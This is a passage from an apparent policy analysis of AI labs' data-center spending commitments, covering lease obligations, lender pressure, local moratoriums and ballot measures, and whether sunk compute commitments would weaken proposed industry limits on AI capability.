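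The same commitments would slow such a cut. In May 2026, the three largest hyperscalers had $379 billion of leases that hadn't yet begun (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Communities are blocking billions in data centers*). Even if the companies stopped signing new leases, these would still begin unless the companies found other tenants or paid to cancel. The credit rating agency Moody's expected six large AI infrastructure companies to spend $785 billion in 2026 and nearly $1 trillion in 2027.

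Lenders may force the industry to slow down before companies choose to. 정 (2026) reports in *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* that shares in the cloud company CoreWeave fell 23.6% in one week of October 2026, and some of its bonds traded at distressed prices. Developers including SB Energy postponed or suspended plans to sell shares. Hyperscalers can pay for much of their construction from their profits, so tighter lending would first hit newer developers and the labs that depend on them.

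### Local votes and moratoriums

Communities can stop a campus that its owner, tenant and lenders all want. Local opposition blocked or stalled at least 48 American data center projects in 2025, worth a combined $156 billion, according to a tracker that Lichtenberg cites. Cancellations rose from six in 2024 to 25 in 2025, with more than 20 in the first quarter of 2026.

On November 3, 2026, voters sided against data centers in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted in ten states, Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Prince George's County, Maryland, has paused data center development, and Lordstown, Ohio, has banned future data centers. In May 2026, Maine's governor was considering a bill to block new data centers above 20 MW until late 2027.

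So far these measures have probably moved more construction than they have prevented. Lichtenberg puts the value of blocked projects at 8–20% of one year's capital spending by the largest companies. Even that range may overstate the effect, because some projects are only stalled, their costs would be spread over several years, and developers can look for another town. In Saline, Michigan, residents voted against a $16 billion data center, but construction began within weeks.

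Local opposition would limit total capacity if it spread to most of the places with available power. It could spread that far, since 71% of Americans in a Gallup survey said they would oppose a data center in their community. Statewide moratoriums would have more effect than town votes because developers couldn't move to the next county.

A tenant may also be able to leave its contract if a local government refuses to approve the data center, since some of Anthropic's commitments depend on regulatory approval. But the moratoriums apply to new construction and don't restrict what a lab does with the chips it already has.

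### Using existing chips for something else

A lab can decide not to train a stronger model without leaving a site or switching off any chips. It can instead use the chips to serve customers, run safety research or improve smaller models. Take-or-pay contracts don't prevent this, because they require the lab to pay for the computing, not to use it for training.

In Larsen and Dean's hypothetical lab, research on more capable models takes 64% of the compute and serving customers takes 19%. If the lab cut that research to 15% and used the freed compute to serve customers, it could meet 3.6 times as much demand. Finding enough customers at once would be difficult, but Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate sales would grow 3.6-fold in about ten months. The shift would also require prices to hold up and chips bought for training to be suitable for serving.

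The greater danger for a lab that holds back alone is losing customers to a competitor with a better model. Customers can switch quickly, while the lab has to keep paying its cloud suppliers. This risk is much smaller if all the leading labs hold back together.

### Whether commitments undermine agreed limits

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They suggested measuring models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

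Large spending commitments could weaken an agreement to limit AI development. A lab may have signed its contracts on the assumption that stronger models would bring in enough revenue to pay for them. If a limit delayed the next model, the lab would still owe the money. It would have a reason to ask for a higher limit, accept weak evidence that its safeguards worked, or leave the agreement. The pressure would be strongest for a lab that might go bankrupt, and weaker for a company like Google that has other profitable businesses.

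Anthropic may soon face a version of this conflict under its own safety policy. The company warned in its November filing that it "may imminently meet" the policy's threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress, which would trigger extra safety rules, though it had not concluded that any existing model met the threshold. Anthropic could therefore face stricter rules while its payments are rising, but the filing does not show that it would relax the rules to make the payments.

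There is also a good case that commitments matter less than they seem to. If a lab can stay solvent, money it owes whether or not it accepts a limit shouldn't affect its decision, by the same logic as the continue-or-stop rule. Accepting the limit costs the lab only the extra profit that a stronger model would have earned. A lab that has contracted for a lot of computing power can still use it to sell its existing models to more people, and an agreement would protect it from losing customers to a rival that ignored the limit.

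An agreement could help labs avoid commitments they don't want. If a lab is signing contracts mainly because it fears that competitors will get ahead, a credible limit on every lab would give it less reason to sign the next one. The lab could also let some of the $213.8 billion in conditional deals lapse if its partners missed their deadlines. This would work only if the labs trusted one another or someone could check that they were complying.

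How much a limit would cost AI companies depends on what it measures. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push labs toward more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also needs chips, so labs could keep using their data centers under a perplexity limit. That would make the limit easier for them to accept, but their models might become much more capable anyway, especially since Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent gains.

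Sunk commitments are a bigger obstacle to limiting construction than to limiting what labs train. A construction limit would leave some companies with buildings that nobody was allowed to finish, whereas under a training limit they would still have working computers and paying customers. A construction limit also becomes more expensive as companies sign more contracts. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between its first filing and the amendment.
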